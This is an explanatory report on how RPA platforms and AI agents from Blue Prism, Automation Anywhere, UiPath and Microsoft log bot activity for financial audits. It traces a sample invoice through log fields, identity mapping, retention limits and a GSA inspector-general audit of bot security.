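Copying the logs to another system protects them better. Companies can export session logs, for example to a file or a separate database, as the bot produces them. Under Blue Prism's *Data Gateways settings*, a company can keep its logs in the platform's database, send them elsewhere, or do both. If it only sends them elsewhere, users can't open new logs in Blue Prism, so doing both is better for an audited bot. The export can omit fields such as inputs and outputs, so the auditor should check that the copy is complete.

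These details come from manuals that mostly cover versions 6.7 to 7.1, and the product has changed since then. In March, pratik.r (2026), an employee of Blue Prism's owner SS&C, announced version 7.5.1 in *Blue Prism Enterprise 7.5.1 is available for download*. This version can notify other systems when a queue item's data or status changes, and each time the bot retries an item after an exception. A company could use these notices to build a history of invoice 4417 outside the platform's database.

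### What the thin log leaves out

The reconstruction shows which steps the bot took, but not whether they had the intended effect. For example, an invoice for $10,100 might arrive against the same $10,000 order. The bot compares the two amounts, gets "Yes" and presses "Post". But if the screen was slow when the bot typed the amount, and the field lost the last digit, the accounting system posts $1,010.

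The production log for this invoice looks the same as the log for a correct posting. A full log wouldn't help much, because it would contain the value the bot sent, $10,100. The mistake happened between the bot and the field, so to find it the auditor needs the accounting system's record or a screenshot, such as those UiPath's software can take.

If the accounting system rejects a posting and the script doesn't check for the error message, no stage fails, so the "Errors Only" logging setting produces no entry.

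The developer can record some of this in the log by adding decision stages. After typing the amount, the bot can read the field back and test whether it matches the invoice. After pressing "Post", it can test whether the accounting system has displayed a document number. Under its production settings, Blue Prism logs both results automatically, adding two short entries per invoice. A "No" can also send the case to a person before the bot moves on.

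## Automation Anywhere: recording who built, started and ran a bot

The draft of invoice 4417 carries the name AP-BOT, which is an account, not a person. Even a complete record of the bot's steps doesn't identify the people behind the account, so an auditor has to go to the control server, in this case the Control Room. Its platform audit log records in some detail who wrote a bot and who started it, but it doesn't cover the accounting system.

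### Five identities behind one posting

When a clerk types an invoice by hand, one person sits at one computer and uses her own accounts. When a bot does it, there may be five different identities:

- the developer who wrote the script
- the person, schedule or other trigger that started the run
- the machine on which the bot ran
- the account logged in to that machine, usually a Windows account
- the account that the bot used in the accounting system

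Automation Anywhere documents separate logins for the Control Room, the machine and the applications a bot works in. In Automation 360, its current platform, unattended bots run under Control Room users called run-as users. Whoever schedules a bot picks a run-as user, and Automation Anywhere says this user can log in to any machine in its assigned pool.

The platform opens the Windows session with credentials stored for the run-as user. If someone else is logged in to a Windows 10 machine, the platform logs that person off and starts a new session, according to Automation Anywhere's *Auto-login support for Bot Agent*. This keeps the bot's work out of other people's sessions.

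The invoice bot could therefore appear as RUNNER-3 in the Control Room, SVC-AP in Windows and AP-BOT in the accounting system. The company should keep a list that connects these names, because an auditor can't guess that they refer to the same bot.

### What the Control Room audit log contains

According to Automation Anywhere's *Audit log*, each log entry gives the time, the event type, the item affected, the user who acted and the device they used. The log also includes failed attempts and why they failed. It has no field for the Windows account or the account in the accounting system. The device listed may be an administrator's laptop rather than the machine that ran the bot, so the run history is a better source for identifying that machine.

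Automation Anywhere's *Audit events list* has several hundred events. These are some that matter for the invoice bot:

| What somebody did | Event in the log |
|---|---|
| Changed the script and saved it | Bot saved |
| Took the shared copy to edit, then returned it | Check out, Check in |
| Created or changed the 2 a.m. schedule | Create automation, Update automation |
| Deployed the bot to run | Deployment automation |
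| Paused the bot during a run | Run bot paused |
| Set the Windows login for a machine | Set device credentials |
| Changed a stored password | Update credential |

Some event names are misleading. "Edit bot" appears only when somebody renames a bot, and "Read credential" appears only when a user opens another person's credential without permission. The list has no event for a bot's ordinary use of a password, so an auditor can't use this log to confirm that the invoice bot fetched AP-BOT's password at 2 a.m.

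Two more events matter if the developer stored the 2% limit as a global value, a setting that bots share. One records a change to the shared value. The other records that a user replaced it with a private value. The replacement would otherwise be easy to miss because the script and the shared setting would not have changed.

In the cloud version, a search covers at most 180 days, and the platform moves the start date later if the auditor asks for a longer period. A search for a whole calendar year would begin in early July and miss the March check-in of version 12. The auditor needs three searches to cover the year.

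To read the log, a user needs permission to view everyone's actions. Automation Anywhere's *System roles* lists this permission for the general administrator and two specialised administrators, but not for basic users or bot developers. The general administrator can also create users and change permissions, so the people who can read the log by default include those whose actions most need checking. Companies can define their own roles, so they could give auditors access to the log without any power to change the platform.

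Users can't edit log entries in the Control Room, but Automation Anywhere lists a separate permission to archive the log, so an auditor should ask who has it. Keeping a copy of the log on another server would help. Automation Anywhere described such exports for version 11, the previous generation of the platform. Automation 360 still records changes to the export settings when a company hosts the Control Room itself.

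The version 11 documentation also says that read-only access and automatic recording protect against users who falsely deny what they did. That works only if each Control Room account belongs to one person, because two administrators who share a login can each blame the other.

### Separating bot creators from bot runners

Automation 360 uses licences to separate the people who write bots from the people who run them. A Bot Creator writes and tests a bot in a private workspace, then checks it in to a public one. According to Automation Anywhere, a Bot Runner can run bots in the public workspace and view their content but can't create or edit them.

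Automation Anywhere's *Change management* calls this dual authorization because one authorized user creates the bot and another runs it, so a developer alone shouldn't be able to put a bot into production. But the second user doesn't have to read the script, and if a schedule starts the bot as RUNNER-3, there may be no second person at all. A developer who can check in a script with a 3% limit may only have to wait for the next run, so the company still needs somebody to approve check-ins.

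Bot Creators can also run bots on their own machines, so a developer with AP-BOT's password could run an unapproved script against the live accounting system.

Administrators group credentials into lockers in the Credential Vault, the platform's password store, and decide who can use each locker, according to Automation Anywhere's *Credentials and lockers in the Credential Vault*. *Create locker* shows that they grant this access to whole roles. If an administrator gives somebody a role for an unrelated reason, that person may also gain the use of AP-BOT's password.

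A developer may need access to the locker to build and test the bot. The company can still keep AP-BOT's password from the developer by using what Automation Anywhere calls a "User-provided" credential. Each user supplies their own value for it, whereas a "Standard" credential has one value for everybody. The same script then logs in with a test account when the developer runs it and with AP-BOT when RUNNER-3 does.

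The role for moving bots from older versions is also worth checking, because by default it lets its holders view and edit the values of all credentials. Someone who still has this role years after the move may be able to look up AP-BOT's password and post invoices by hand.

### Tracing invoice 4417 to a person

Suppose Lopez wrote the invoice bot, Shah administers the Control Room, and Kim is a clerk in accounts payable. The company could run the same script in two ways:

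| Identity | Attended: Kim starts the bot at 9 a.m. | Unattended: a schedule starts it at 2 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Lopez | Lopez |
| Who or what started the run | Kim | A schedule that Shah created |
| Machine | Kim's computer | VM-07 |
| Windows account | Kim's | SVC-AP |
| Account in the accounting system | Kim's | AP-BOT |

In the attended version, the accounting system records Kim's name but not whether she or the bot typed the amount. If the run history shows that Kim's bot ran from 9:00 to 9:20 and the draft was created at 9:12, the bot probably typed it. Kim could have paused the bot and typed the entry herself, but then the audit log should show the pause. If the amount is wrong, it matters who typed it, because a mistake in the script could affect hundreds of other invoices, while a slip by Kim affects only one.

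Kim also shouldn't approve this draft, since the accounting system treats it as hers. In the unattended version she can approve it, because the draft belongs to AP-BOT.

The unattended version takes more work to trace:

1. The accounting system shows that AP-BOT saved the draft at 2:14 a.m.
2. The company's list of accounts connects AP-BOT with the invoice bot and RUNNER-3.
3. The run history shows that the invoice bot ran on VM-07 from 2:00 to 5:00.
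4. The audit log shows that Shah created the schedule and that Lopez checked in version 12 in March.

Nobody is at the keyboard when the bot runs, but the audit trail identifies who wrote the rule and who scheduled the run. The company has to decide in advance who is responsible for the bot's postings, and it might well name a manager in accounts payable instead of either of them.

Step 3 relies on the run history, where Automation Anywhere lists each run's bot, device and status, and the user who created it. A run can be created by one user and run as another. In a sample record from 2019 that Automation Anywhere published for version 11, user 4 created a run that ran as user 21, named "docs-bot". An auditor who read only the run-as name would have found a bot account instead of the user who created the run.

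The history also records all the invoices in a run as one activity, so it has no entry for 4417. The auditor has to match the draft to the run by time, which fails if two runs were using AP-BOT at 2:14. Since a machine can run only one bot at a time, the auditor could still identify the run if the accounting system records which machine each entry came from.

### Shared accounts and combined duties

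Companies often make this matching harder than necessary. In a 2022 article for ISACA, an IT audit and security association, Poonam Gupta names generic usernames, shared bot passwords and excessive access as the most common pitfalls in setting up bots. She gives no figures, but she has worked on Sarbanes-Oxley audits, and these mistakes are easy to make.

Suppose the company uses AP-BOT for three bots, which enter invoices, update supplier records and make payments. If all three are running at 2:14, the name AP-BOT doesn't identify the one that saved the draft. The account also needs the permissions of all three. The invoice bot can then pay suppliers, although its job doesn't require it, and a developer who can edit only that bot could add a payment step. Separate accounts would fix both problems, but the company would have more passwords to manage.

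A single bot that legitimately has several duties is a harder case. Companies separate the job of adding suppliers from the job of paying them so that an employee can't invent a supplier and send it money. This rule may still be needed for bots because, although a scripted bot has no motive to steal, Lopez might have one. If she writes a bot that does both jobs, she can use it to add a fake supplier and pay it.

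Splitting the work between two bots with separate accounts would satisfy a check for conflicting permissions in the accounting system, but it wouldn't help much if Lopez wrote both bots or if one administrator could use both passwords. To find out, the auditor has to compare who checked in each script and who has access to each locker.

### The audit of the General Services Administration's bots

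The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for the US government, began using bots in 2018. By December 2022 it had 119 active bots and 24 retired ones. GSA OIG's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), a report by the agency's independent inspector general, examined whether the program followed federal and agency security rules. The report is a rare public account of how an organization monitored its bots, though it was not a Sarbanes-Oxley audit.

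GSA's own policy required three kinds of monitoring:

- **Baseline monitoring** would alert managers if a bot read, wrote or moved more data than it was authorized to. GSA never developed the ability to do this.
- **Weekly log reviews** were the job of the custodians, the employees who ran the bots. GSA never gave them access to the logs.
- **Annual reviews** would decide whether each bot could stay in use. GSA didn't complete them.

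A company could easily repeat the second mistake in the Control Room, where the basic role doesn't include permission to read the audit log. GSA's staff told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic. In February 2023, during the audit, the agency removed all three from its policy.

The policy also required the security plan for each system to explain whether bots logged in with their own credentials, a custodian's or a named robot user's. GSA OIG checked the plans for 16 systems that bots used. None met the policy's requirements on bots, and 7 didn't mention bots. Ten failed to list and authorize the bots' accounts, so nobody could have used those plans to identify an unfamiliar bot account.

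GSA did worse at removing access to retired bots. It had assigned 56 custodians to the 24 bots, and it removed only one custodian's access within 14 days of a bot's retirement. Eight still had access at the time of the audit. Seven custodians of a bot that handled personal data such as social security numbers kept their access for almost ten months. The program's director said that GSA hadn't removed any of the 13 developers' access to the retired bots or the systems behind them. GSA OIG didn't report any misuse of this access.

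GSA agreed with all seven recommendations but disputed parts of the finding. It wrote that its policy changes "ensured bots operate securely initially and on an ongoing basis". GSA OIG replied that the agency had removed requirements as auditors pointed out that it wasn't meeting them. GSA agreed to restore the requirement that security plans cover bots.

GSA argued that its 14-day rule for retired bots only required staff to notify account managers, and that it disabled the bots themselves promptly. GSA OIG also describes the rule as a deadline for notification, so the 55 late removals are weaker evidence of a policy breach than they first appear. But disabling a bot doesn't remove a person's access to the systems it used, and ten months is a long delay whether the deadline was for notification or removal.

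In April 2026, GSA OIG still listed four of the seven recommendations as open, including those on assessing the monitoring controls and enforcing the policy. The recommendation on access to retired bots was no longer listed as open.

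## UiPath: recording exceptions, screenshots and video

A UiPath log entry has the script's version, the machine and the Windows account together, so an auditor has less matching to do than with Blue Prism or Automation Anywhere. UiPath's software can also record the bot's screen. A recording could in principle reveal the posting of $1,010, where the field lost the last digit of $10,100. But Orchestrator probably wouldn't have one, because the recording feature is mainly for runs that fail, and this run didn't fail.

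### The fields of a log entry

UiPath calls a run a job, and each step in a script an activity. UiPath's *Log fields* lists what every log entry contains by default. Developers can add fields of their own with an activity named "Add Log Fields", but they can't use it to override the fields marked "Yes" here:

| Field | Contents | Protected from override? |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The text of the entry | No |
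| Level | How serious or detailed the entry is | No |
| Timestamp | When the logged action happened | No |
| File name | The workflow file that was running, which may be one of several in a script | No |
| Job ID | The run | Yes |
| Process name and version | The script and its version number | Yes |
| Windows identity | The user account that performed the action | No |
| Robot name | The bot's name in Orchestrator | Yes |
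| Machine name | The computer's name | No |
| Machine ID | The computer's ID | Yes |
| Organization ID | The company's organization in Orchestrator | Yes |

The version number is the most useful of these for an audit because the auditor doesn't have to infer the version from dates. But the process name and version require an active connection to Orchestrator, so a script running on a disconnected machine may leave entries without them.

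The Windows identity and the machine name are not protected, so a dishonest developer might try to have the script write another account's name into the log. UiPath warns that a custom field with the same name as a default one can corrupt the logging and disrupt the run, so the attempt might be easy to notice. A reviewer could also find the step in the script. An auditor with doubts can check the machine ID, which is protected, and then look up who was logged in to that machine in the Windows records.

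No default field records the account that the bot used in the accounting system, so the auditor still needs the company's list of accounts to connect the entry with AP-BOT.

### Log levels and the debugging log

The chosen log level determines how much of this reaches Orchestrator. UiPath has six levels, plus "Off". From least to most detail, they are Critical, Error, Warning, Information, Trace and Verbose. At the default level, Information, the log records the start and end of each run, the start and end of each case from a queue, any error that stops the run, and any messages the developer added.

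The Verbose level adds the debugging log, with entries for the start and end of every activity. Each entry contains the activity's name, type, state (executing, closed or faulted) and arguments (the values that go in and come out). For invoice 4417, one entry might show an activity named "Type amount" with 10250 among its arguments. According to UiPath's *Log levels*, entries at Information and above leave out argument values to keep sensitive data out of Orchestrator, unless the developer adds them on purpose. An auditor who opens an ordinary production log therefore won't find the amount the bot typed.

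Developers can get this wrong without noticing. Suppose Lopez uses the "Write Line" activity to log the invoice and order amounts. UiPath's *Understanding robot logs* explains that this activity creates entries at the Trace level. She will see them if she tests the bot at that level, but under the default setting Orchestrator never receives them. She should instead use the "Log Message" activity and set its level to Information.

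An administrator can override a machine's logging level by setting one for the robot's account in Orchestrator. As with Blue Prism's machine-wide override, the script's version history won't show the change. If the administrator chooses "Warning", the robot stops logging entries for individual invoices.

Leaving every bot on Verbose isn't practical either. UiPath reports that an SQL database of logs starts to slow down at about 2 million entries and becomes severely slow at about 6 million. If a script runs 60 activities per invoice, Verbose produces at least 120 entries per invoice, or 4.8 million a year for 40,000 invoices. The default level produces two per invoice, or 80,000 a year. Verbose entries may also go missing, because UiPath's cloud service ignores any entry larger than 50 KB. Most entries are around 2 KB, but one containing a whole table could exceed the limit.

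The platform handles lost connections better. If a bot can't reach Orchestrator, it stores its entries on the machine and sends them later. Companies that host Orchestrator themselves can also send logs to several independent stores. UiPath calls these "non-repudiation logs", which seems fair only if different people administer the stores.

*Towards Intelligent Robotic Process Automation for BPMers* (Agostinelli, Marrella and Mecella, 2020) tested ten RPA tools on a purchasing process with around 400,000 orders. It rated each tool's logs on a five-star scale from process mining, a field that uses event records to reconstruct how work was done. UiPath and Automation Anywhere got two stars, and the best tool got three. Blue Prism was not among the ten.

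*Bot Log Mining*, by Egger, ter Hofstede and colleagues, compares the logs of the three main vendors. It checks them for ten attributes needed to combine a bot's log with a log of the business process, including the activity's name, the bot's identity and the script's version. UiPath's logs had standard fields for nine, lacking only a link between the bot's action and the business document, such as an invoice number. Blue Prism's had standard fields for six. Automation Anywhere's had one only for the time, and developers had to add the rest. But the program that Egger and colleagues wrote reads UiPath's detailed Trace entries, so a UiPath bot on the default setting would log fewer of the attributes.

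### Tying a run to an invoice

The bot may handle 180 invoices in one run, so an auditor who wants to know about invoice 4417 needs a record of that individual invoice. UiPath's transaction records provide this. UiPath logs a transaction start entry when the bot takes an item from a queue, and a transaction end entry when the script sets the item's final status.

The following entries are an illustration, with invented values and shortened IDs. The bot starts on invoice 4417 during Monday night's run:

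```json
{
  "message": "EnterInvoices transaction started",
  "level": "Information",
  "timeStamp": "2026-04-14T02:13:41",
  "fileName": "Process",
  "jobId": "7c1e",
  "processName": "EnterInvoices",
  "processVersion": "12.0.0",
  "windowsIdentity": "CORP\\SVC-AP",
  "robotName": "RUNNER-3",
  "machineName": "VM-07",
  "initiatedBy": "Orchestrator",
  "queueName": "SupplierInvoices",
  "transactionID": "b52f",
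  "transactionState": "Started"
}
```

The end entry has the same process, job and machine, and these further values:

```json
{
  "message": "EnterInvoices transaction ended",
  "timeStamp": "2026-04-14T02:14:22",
  "transactionID": "b52f",
  "transactionState": "Ended",
  "transactionStatus": "Failed",
  "transactionExecutionTime": 41,
  "processingExceptionType": "BusinessException",
  "processingExceptionReason": "Amount is more than 2% over the order",
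  "queueItemPriority": "Normal"
}
```

UiPath lists six possible sources for the "initiatedBy" value, including Orchestrator, the command line and Studio, the tool in which developers write scripts. If an entry for a production invoice has the value "Studio", somebody probably ran the bot from the design tool, perhaps with an unapproved script.

Neither entry contains the number 4417. The transaction ID leads to the queue item, which can hold the invoice's data and any output the script returned. Lopez could have the script return the order amount and the accounting system's document number, which would give the auditor a short record of each invoice without the debugging log. She could also add the invoice number as a custom field. Custom fields appear in all later entries until the script removes them, so if she forgets to remove or update this one, the next invoice's entries will also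 contain 4417.

Queue items are harder to alter afterwards in UiPath than in Blue Prism, where a user can edit an item's status by hand. UiPath no longer lets programs change an item's data through the interface for setting results once the item has failed or succeeded. If the machine crashes halfway through an invoice, the log will have a start entry but no end entry, and Orchestrator marks the item as "Abandoned" after about 24 hours. An auditor checking for completeness should therefore count both start and end entries.

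### Business exceptions and application exceptions

When a transaction fails, the script can report a business exception for a problem with the data or an application exception for a technical failure. UiPath separates the two because the type decides whether the bot tries again. If the queue allows automatic retries, Orchestrator retries the item after an application exception, because a frozen application may have recovered. By default it doesn't retry after a business exception, since the data will still be wrong.

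Invoice 4417 is a business exception because the amount will be over the limit however often the bot tries. Monday night's log should therefore have 9 business exceptions, one for each draft in the accounting system. These are easy to count because the exception type has its own field. According to UiPath's *How-to*, a guide to building reports from the logs, UiPath only added this field in version 2018.1.

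The counts depend on the developer's choices, though. The script sets the status and the type of exception, and the reason is whatever text the developer wrote. Lopez could reasonably have marked invoice 4417 as a success, since the bot did what it should with an invoice over the limit. All 180 transactions would then be recorded as successful, and the auditor would need another field to find the nine that went to a person. If Lopez labelled the invoice as an application exception by mistake, the bot might try it again and save a second draft.

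A correctly labelled exception can also lead to a duplicate posting. Suppose the bot presses "Post" and the accounting system posts the invoice, but the screen freezes before the document number appears. The script reports an application exception, Orchestrator retries the item, and the bot posts the invoice again unless the accounting system blocks duplicates. UiPath's log would contain one failure and one success, just as it would if the first attempt had posted nothing, so the auditor has to check the accounting system's log to find out whether the first attempt posted the invoice.

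Reviewers can also record their follow-up in Orchestrator by marking a failed item as "In Review" or "Verified", and the platform keeps a history of these changes. But "Verified" does little beyond changing a label and preventing further retries. For an auditor, the mark is evidence that someone signed off on the item, but little evidence of what they checked.

### How the screen recording works

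Orchestrator can record a job's screen as screenshots or video. Both work only for unattended bots, so Orchestrator would not record the screen if Kim ran the invoice bot in her own session. UiPath presents the feature as a way to troubleshoot failed jobs.

The screenshots cover the last moments before a failure. By default, the bot takes one every 500 milliseconds over the last 40 seconds, or about 80 pictures. An administrator can shorten the interval to 250 milliseconds and extend the period to 120 seconds, for up to 480 pictures. Another setting reduces their size.

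Video is off by default. When a company turns it on, Orchestrator keeps the last three minutes of the execution, and the company chooses among three options:

- **Failed jobs** keeps a video only if the whole job fails.
- **Failed queue transactions** keeps a video if an item such as an invoice fails. It works only if the script uses UiPath's own queue activities to update the item.
- **All jobs** keeps a video of successful jobs as well. UiPath recommends it for a short time, to look for odd behaviour, and then a switch to failed jobs to save bandwidth and storage.

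The player displays the video next to the log. Orchestrator matches the log entries to the video by time, so a user can click on an entry and jump to that moment. This helps developers find out why a bot stopped. For example, a developer could click on an error at 2:14:20 and see that a software update window was covering the "Post" button. The log alone might only show that the bot couldn't find the button.

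Access to the recordings depends on a permission with separate rights to view, create and delete them. Orchestrator's audit log covers recording activity, but an auditor who relies on a video should still ask who can delete recordings.

### Failures that leave no pictures

No activity failed in the $1,010 posting, so the transaction and the job both count as successes. A company that records only failed jobs has no video. If it also records failed transactions, Orchestrator should have a video related to invoice 4417, which the bot handled correctly, but none for the invoice it posted with the wrong amount.

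Recording all jobs would hardly help. The run processes 180 invoices between 2:00 and 5:00, about one a minute, so a recording of the last three minutes would show roughly three of them. The debugging log wouldn't resolve the question either, because it has the same gap as Blue Prism's full log.

Scripts that handle their own errors create a second gap. UiPath's *Job states* defines a job as "Faulted" if it failed to start or threw an error that the script didn't handle. In *Orchestrator: Successful but has errors*, a user of UiPath's forum asked why a job that hadn't completed its work was marked "Successful". He had put the entire script inside a block that caught any error and logged it as an ordinary information message. Other users explained that the job counts as successful unless the script throws the error again. An auditor who searched that log for Error-level entries might have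 found none.

That user had made a beginner's mistake, but UiPath's standard template, the Robotic Enterprise Framework, has a similar effect. UiPath designed it around good practice for logging and exceptions. It catches the errors from one item so that the bot can go on to the next, which is sensible when there are 179 other invoices to process. A support article, *Media Recording Not Working*, warns that a bot built on the template probably won't produce a recording because the template catches the error, and suggests changing the script to throw the error again. The template also has a setting that marks the job as faulted after too many technical errors in a row, but it is off by default.

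The newer option to record failed transactions should fix much of this, because it depends on the item's status rather than the job's. The template also takes its own screenshot after a technical error, but not after a business exception like 4417. In the forum thread *System error RE Framework*, a user explains that the template saves the screenshot in a project folder named "Exceptions_Screenshots". That folder is separate from Orchestrator's recordings, so the company has to decide who can open it and how long to keep its contents.

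Recording can also fail for technical reasons. According to the support article, the bot can't take screenshots if its remote desktop session is disconnected, which can happen when a person logs in to the machine during a run and then disconnects. An auditor would especially want to see a run during which somebody logged in to the bot's machine.

Finally, a bot may suspend its job while it waits for a person. If the invoice bot did this until accounts payable had decided about 4417, the video would cover only what happened after the job resumed and would omit the earlier comparison with the order.

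### What is left when the auditor arrives

UiPath's cloud service deletes most of these records within weeks or months:

| Record | How long UiPath's cloud service keeps it |
|---|---|
| Video of a failed job or transaction | 14 days (7 on the free Community plan) |
| Video of a successful job | 7 days (3 on the Community plan) |
| Screenshots | 30 days |
| Run log | At most 31 days |
| Records of completed jobs | 30 days by default, up to 180 |
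| Completed queue items | 30 days by default, up to 180 |

The bot handled invoice 4417 on April 14. Any video of it would be gone after April 28, and the run log by mid-May. Even with the longest retention setting, Orchestrator would delete the job and the queue item in October. An auditor who selects the invoice in January would find nothing about it in Orchestrator and would have to rely on any copies the company had saved.

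Companies can prevent this without much work. UiPath advises companies that need run logs for longer to export them regularly, and its *Process Data Retention Policy* explains how to archive job records instead of deleting them. UiPath's reporting product, Insights, keeps its own copy of jobs, queues and run logs. *How Does Data Retention Work On Insights Instances Hosted On Automation Cloud* lists a retention period of two years by default and five years on an advanced plan. Users can also keep videos, but only by downloading them within two weeks.

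The retention periods fit UiPath's stated purpose for the recordings. Fourteen days is long enough for a developer, who needs to see a failure within the week to repair the bot. An auditor needs evidence about the whole year, including the many nights when nothing failed, and three minutes of video from a few failed runs is a poor sample of the year.

Auditors of scripted bots could manage without pictures of the screen, because the version number in the log identifies the script, the script contains the 2% limit, and the transaction records show which invoices went to a person. UiPath's *About logs* lists the package's name and version among the details recorded for package uploads, and companies can export up to five years of this audit data. Pictures are more useful for auditing an agent such as UiPath's ScreenPlay, which has no script to read.

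A company could still have the script take a screenshot before every posting and save it under the invoice number. At 200 KB each, 40,000 screenshots would need only 8 GB a year. But somebody would have to look at them, whereas a computer can compare the 40,000 posted amounts in the accounting system with the suppliers' invoices in minutes. That comparison would find the $1,010 posting without relying on anything the bot recorded.

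## Microsoft and UiPath: records of model-driven agents on the same platforms

Microsoft and UiPath each sell both scripted bots and model-driven agents, so their records of the two are easy to compare. Both vendors save a screenshot of every step by default for agents, but make this optional for scripted bots. Without the screenshots, a reader often couldn't tell what an agent's click was for.

### Power Automate's log of a script

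Microsoft's RPA product, Power Automate, runs scripted bots called desktop flows. According to Microsoft's *Monitor run details*, the page for each run shows its start, duration and status, the machine and Windows user, and the inputs and outputs. It also lists each of the bot's actions with its start time, name, duration, result and "action index", which is the action's line number in the script.

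Suppose Lopez rebuilds the invoice bot in Power Automate, with the 2% test on line 14, the click on "Post" on line 15 and the message to accounts payable on line 18. If the log for invoice 4417 jumps from line 14 to line 18, the invoice went to a person. The auditor needs the version of the script that ran to interpret these line numbers, because they shift whenever Lopez inserts a line. The "Version" field on the run page gives the version of the Power Automate software on the machine, but according to Microsoft, the table behind the page has a separate column for the version of the process.

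An administrator can log the actions of every run (the default), only those of runs with an error, or none. If a run fails under the second setting, Microsoft keeps all of the run's actions, including those that succeeded, whereas UiPath's videos keep only the last three minutes. But the posting of $1,010 involved no error, so under that setting the night's run would leave no list of actions. Microsoft's *View unattended run video logs in portal* (2026) announces a preview, from September 15, of recordings that show the last moments before an unattended run fails, so these would not cover that night's run either.

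Power Automate's newer log format, V2, has five levels of detail. "Full", the default, includes conditions such as the 2% test. The next level, "Debug", mainly records each action's outputs, such as the order amount. Debug is therefore almost the reverse of Blue Prism's advice to keep the decisions and drop the values. Either approach can work for a reader who has the script.

### Copilot Studio's log of an agent

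Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building agents. Its computer use tool lets an agent operate a Windows computer. The developer writes an instruction for the tool and chooses its model and machine. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* dates the preview of the tool's detailed log to January 2026 and the tool's general release to May.

Microsoft lists the log's contents:

| Part of the log | What it contains |
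|---|---|
| Summary | The instruction, inputs, duration, number of actions and screenshots, number of times the agent asked a person for help, machine, and machine login |
| Activity | For each action, its type, screen coordinates, time, user context and screenshot |
| Session replay | The screenshots in order |
| Websites and applications | What the agent accessed |
| Credentials used | The logins the agent used for websites and other resources |

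A separate transcript view shows the model's reasoning messages beside the actions.

UiPath's and Automation Anywhere's bot logs have no standard field for the account used in the accounting system, but the list of credentials identifies it. If the invoice agent logs in with credentials stored in Copilot Studio, its log should show the account name, AP-BOT, directly. The log doesn't have to include the password, and Microsoft says the model never receives stored credentials.

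The machine login may be less helpful. According to Microsoft's *Automate web and desktop apps with computer use (preview)*, an agent uses its maker's credentials by default. Microsoft warns that anyone who uses a shared agent can then act with its maker's access on that machine. If Lopez accepts the default and shares the agent with Kim, the machine login will be Lopez's even when Kim starts the run.

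The screenshots would probably show the $1,010 posting, since the one taken after the agent types $10,100 should have $1,010 in the field. The agent might notice the missing digit and correct it, because it looks at the screen before its next action.

The agent can pause and email a reviewer for help, and the run stops if nobody replies in time. The model determines when these requests are sent, so their number doesn't show how many cases needed review. Microsoft cautions that the model may fail to send a request when a person would want one, and that companies shouldn't use these requests to enforce their own rules. If there are no requests on a night with nine invoices over the limit, the agent may have posted all nine without review.

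According to Microsoft, in the preview version only the person who built the agent received these requests and could open the detailed log in the activity panel. Lopez would therefore have approved exceptions for an agent she had built herself. A company should check whether the released version still works this way.

### Detail levels and retention

The computer-use log has three levels of detail: "All data", which is the default, "Data without screenshots", and "Minimal", which currently does the same as the second. An administrator who wants to save storage might choose the second level without realizing that the log would still contain a click at, say, position (812, 430), but not whether the button there was "Post" or "Cancel". The reader would have to rely on the model's own explanation of the click.

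Microsoft deletes these logs after seven days unless the company chooses a longer period or keeps them forever. Invoice 4417 came in on April 14, so by default the details would be gone after April 21, even sooner than UiPath's run logs. The agent's ordinary transcript contains basic logs and screenshots regardless of these settings, so an auditor who finds the detailed log empty should ask for the transcript.

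Administrators can also send records of computer-use runs to Purview, Microsoft's product for compliance and audit searches, regardless of the detail level or retention period. Purview also holds Copilot Studio's equivalent of the platform audit log. According to Microsoft, this log records who published an agent, changed one of its components or updated a setting stored outside it, with details of the updated properties. A customer can't turn off the collection of these administrative events but can disable the audit logs in Purview. An auditor should change a test agent's instruction and check what Purview records, because the wording of the instruction is now part of the control.

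### One set of tables for scripts and agents

Power Automate and Copilot Studio both store their logs in Dataverse, Microsoft's business database, and share tables there. The flow session table has a row for each run, and the flow log table has rows for the events within a run. According to Microsoft's instructions for computer use, the agent's logs go in both of these tables and in a third for attached files.

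Microsoft's documentation for the tables also lists values for both agents and scripts. In the flow session table, the column that records what triggered a run has the option "Cua", for computer-using agent, alongside the options for desktop flows. In the flow log table, the type "DesktopFlowRunAction" marks a step in a script, "CuaReasoningStep" marks a step by an agent, and another type marks an agent's request to a person.

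The records of scripts and agents overlap less under the default settings. Unless an administrator switches to the V2 format, Power Automate stores a script's actions in a file attached to the flow session row. Script and agent runs are then still recorded in the same table, but only the agents' steps are in the flow log.

The shared tables mostly help auditors. An auditor can use a single search to find everything that ran on VM-07 on Monday night, with the user name, start time and status of each run. The company can also extend its existing reports and access rules to agents.

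But reports set up before the agents may miss their steps. The sample search in Microsoft's guide to desktop flow logs selects only records of the type used for scripted actions. If a company built its monthly review on that sample, the review would still run after the invoice agent replaced the bot, but it would contain none of the agent's steps.

Deleting the row for a run also deletes its flow log entries and, as Microsoft's documentation of the table for attached files shows, those files. People or programs with the right permissions can also change existing entries in the flow log table, so the auditor should ask who has those permissions. Dataverse's auditing feature can cover the V2 log but not the older file.

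An agent's row is also less useful on its own than the same kind of row from a script. A reader can trace a script's row to a line that somebody wrote and approved before the run, but can trace an agent's row to nothing outside the run except a general instruction. Neither table has a column for the AI model. The model's name might be in the flow log's free-form data column, but Microsoft doesn't list it among the contents of the computer-use log.

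The scripts may be changing too. The flow log has entry types for requests to repair a selector during an unattended run, and for the responses. A selector is the description a script uses to find a button. If a repair makes the bot click a different button, the script alone no longer determines what the bot did.

### Inside a ScreenPlay trace

UiPath's ScreenPlay is an activity that a developer can place in an ordinary UiPath script. The script passes it an instruction, and a model operates the screen. The script can still take invoices from a queue, so a company using ScreenPlay still gets the same kind of transaction records it had for the scripted bot.

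By default, ScreenPlay also creates an execution trace, a file that opens in a web browser. UiPath's *Running and inspecting the execution results* describes the trace's parts. The invoice values here are invented.

| Part of the trace | What it contains | Example for invoice 4417 |
|---|---|---|
| Header | The prompt, a trace ID and the time | "Enter invoices that match their orders" |
| Totals | Total duration, time spent on each kind of work, and the amount of text the model processed | 94 seconds |
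| Screenshots | The screen at each step, with boxes around the elements the agent used | The entry form, with a box around "Post" |
| Thinking | The model's reasoning text, if reasoning is on | "The supplier and order number match" |
| Step info | Details of the element the agent targeted | The "Post" button |
| Activity data | The type of action, its arguments and the application | Type 10250 |
| Error | Error messages and any fallback actions | None |

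The boxes let a reader see the button behind a click like the one at (812, 430) without looking up coordinates. The trace also improves on UiPath's default log for scripted bots by including the action arguments. It may not identify the invoice, though, so Lopez should have the script store the trace ID with the invoice number.

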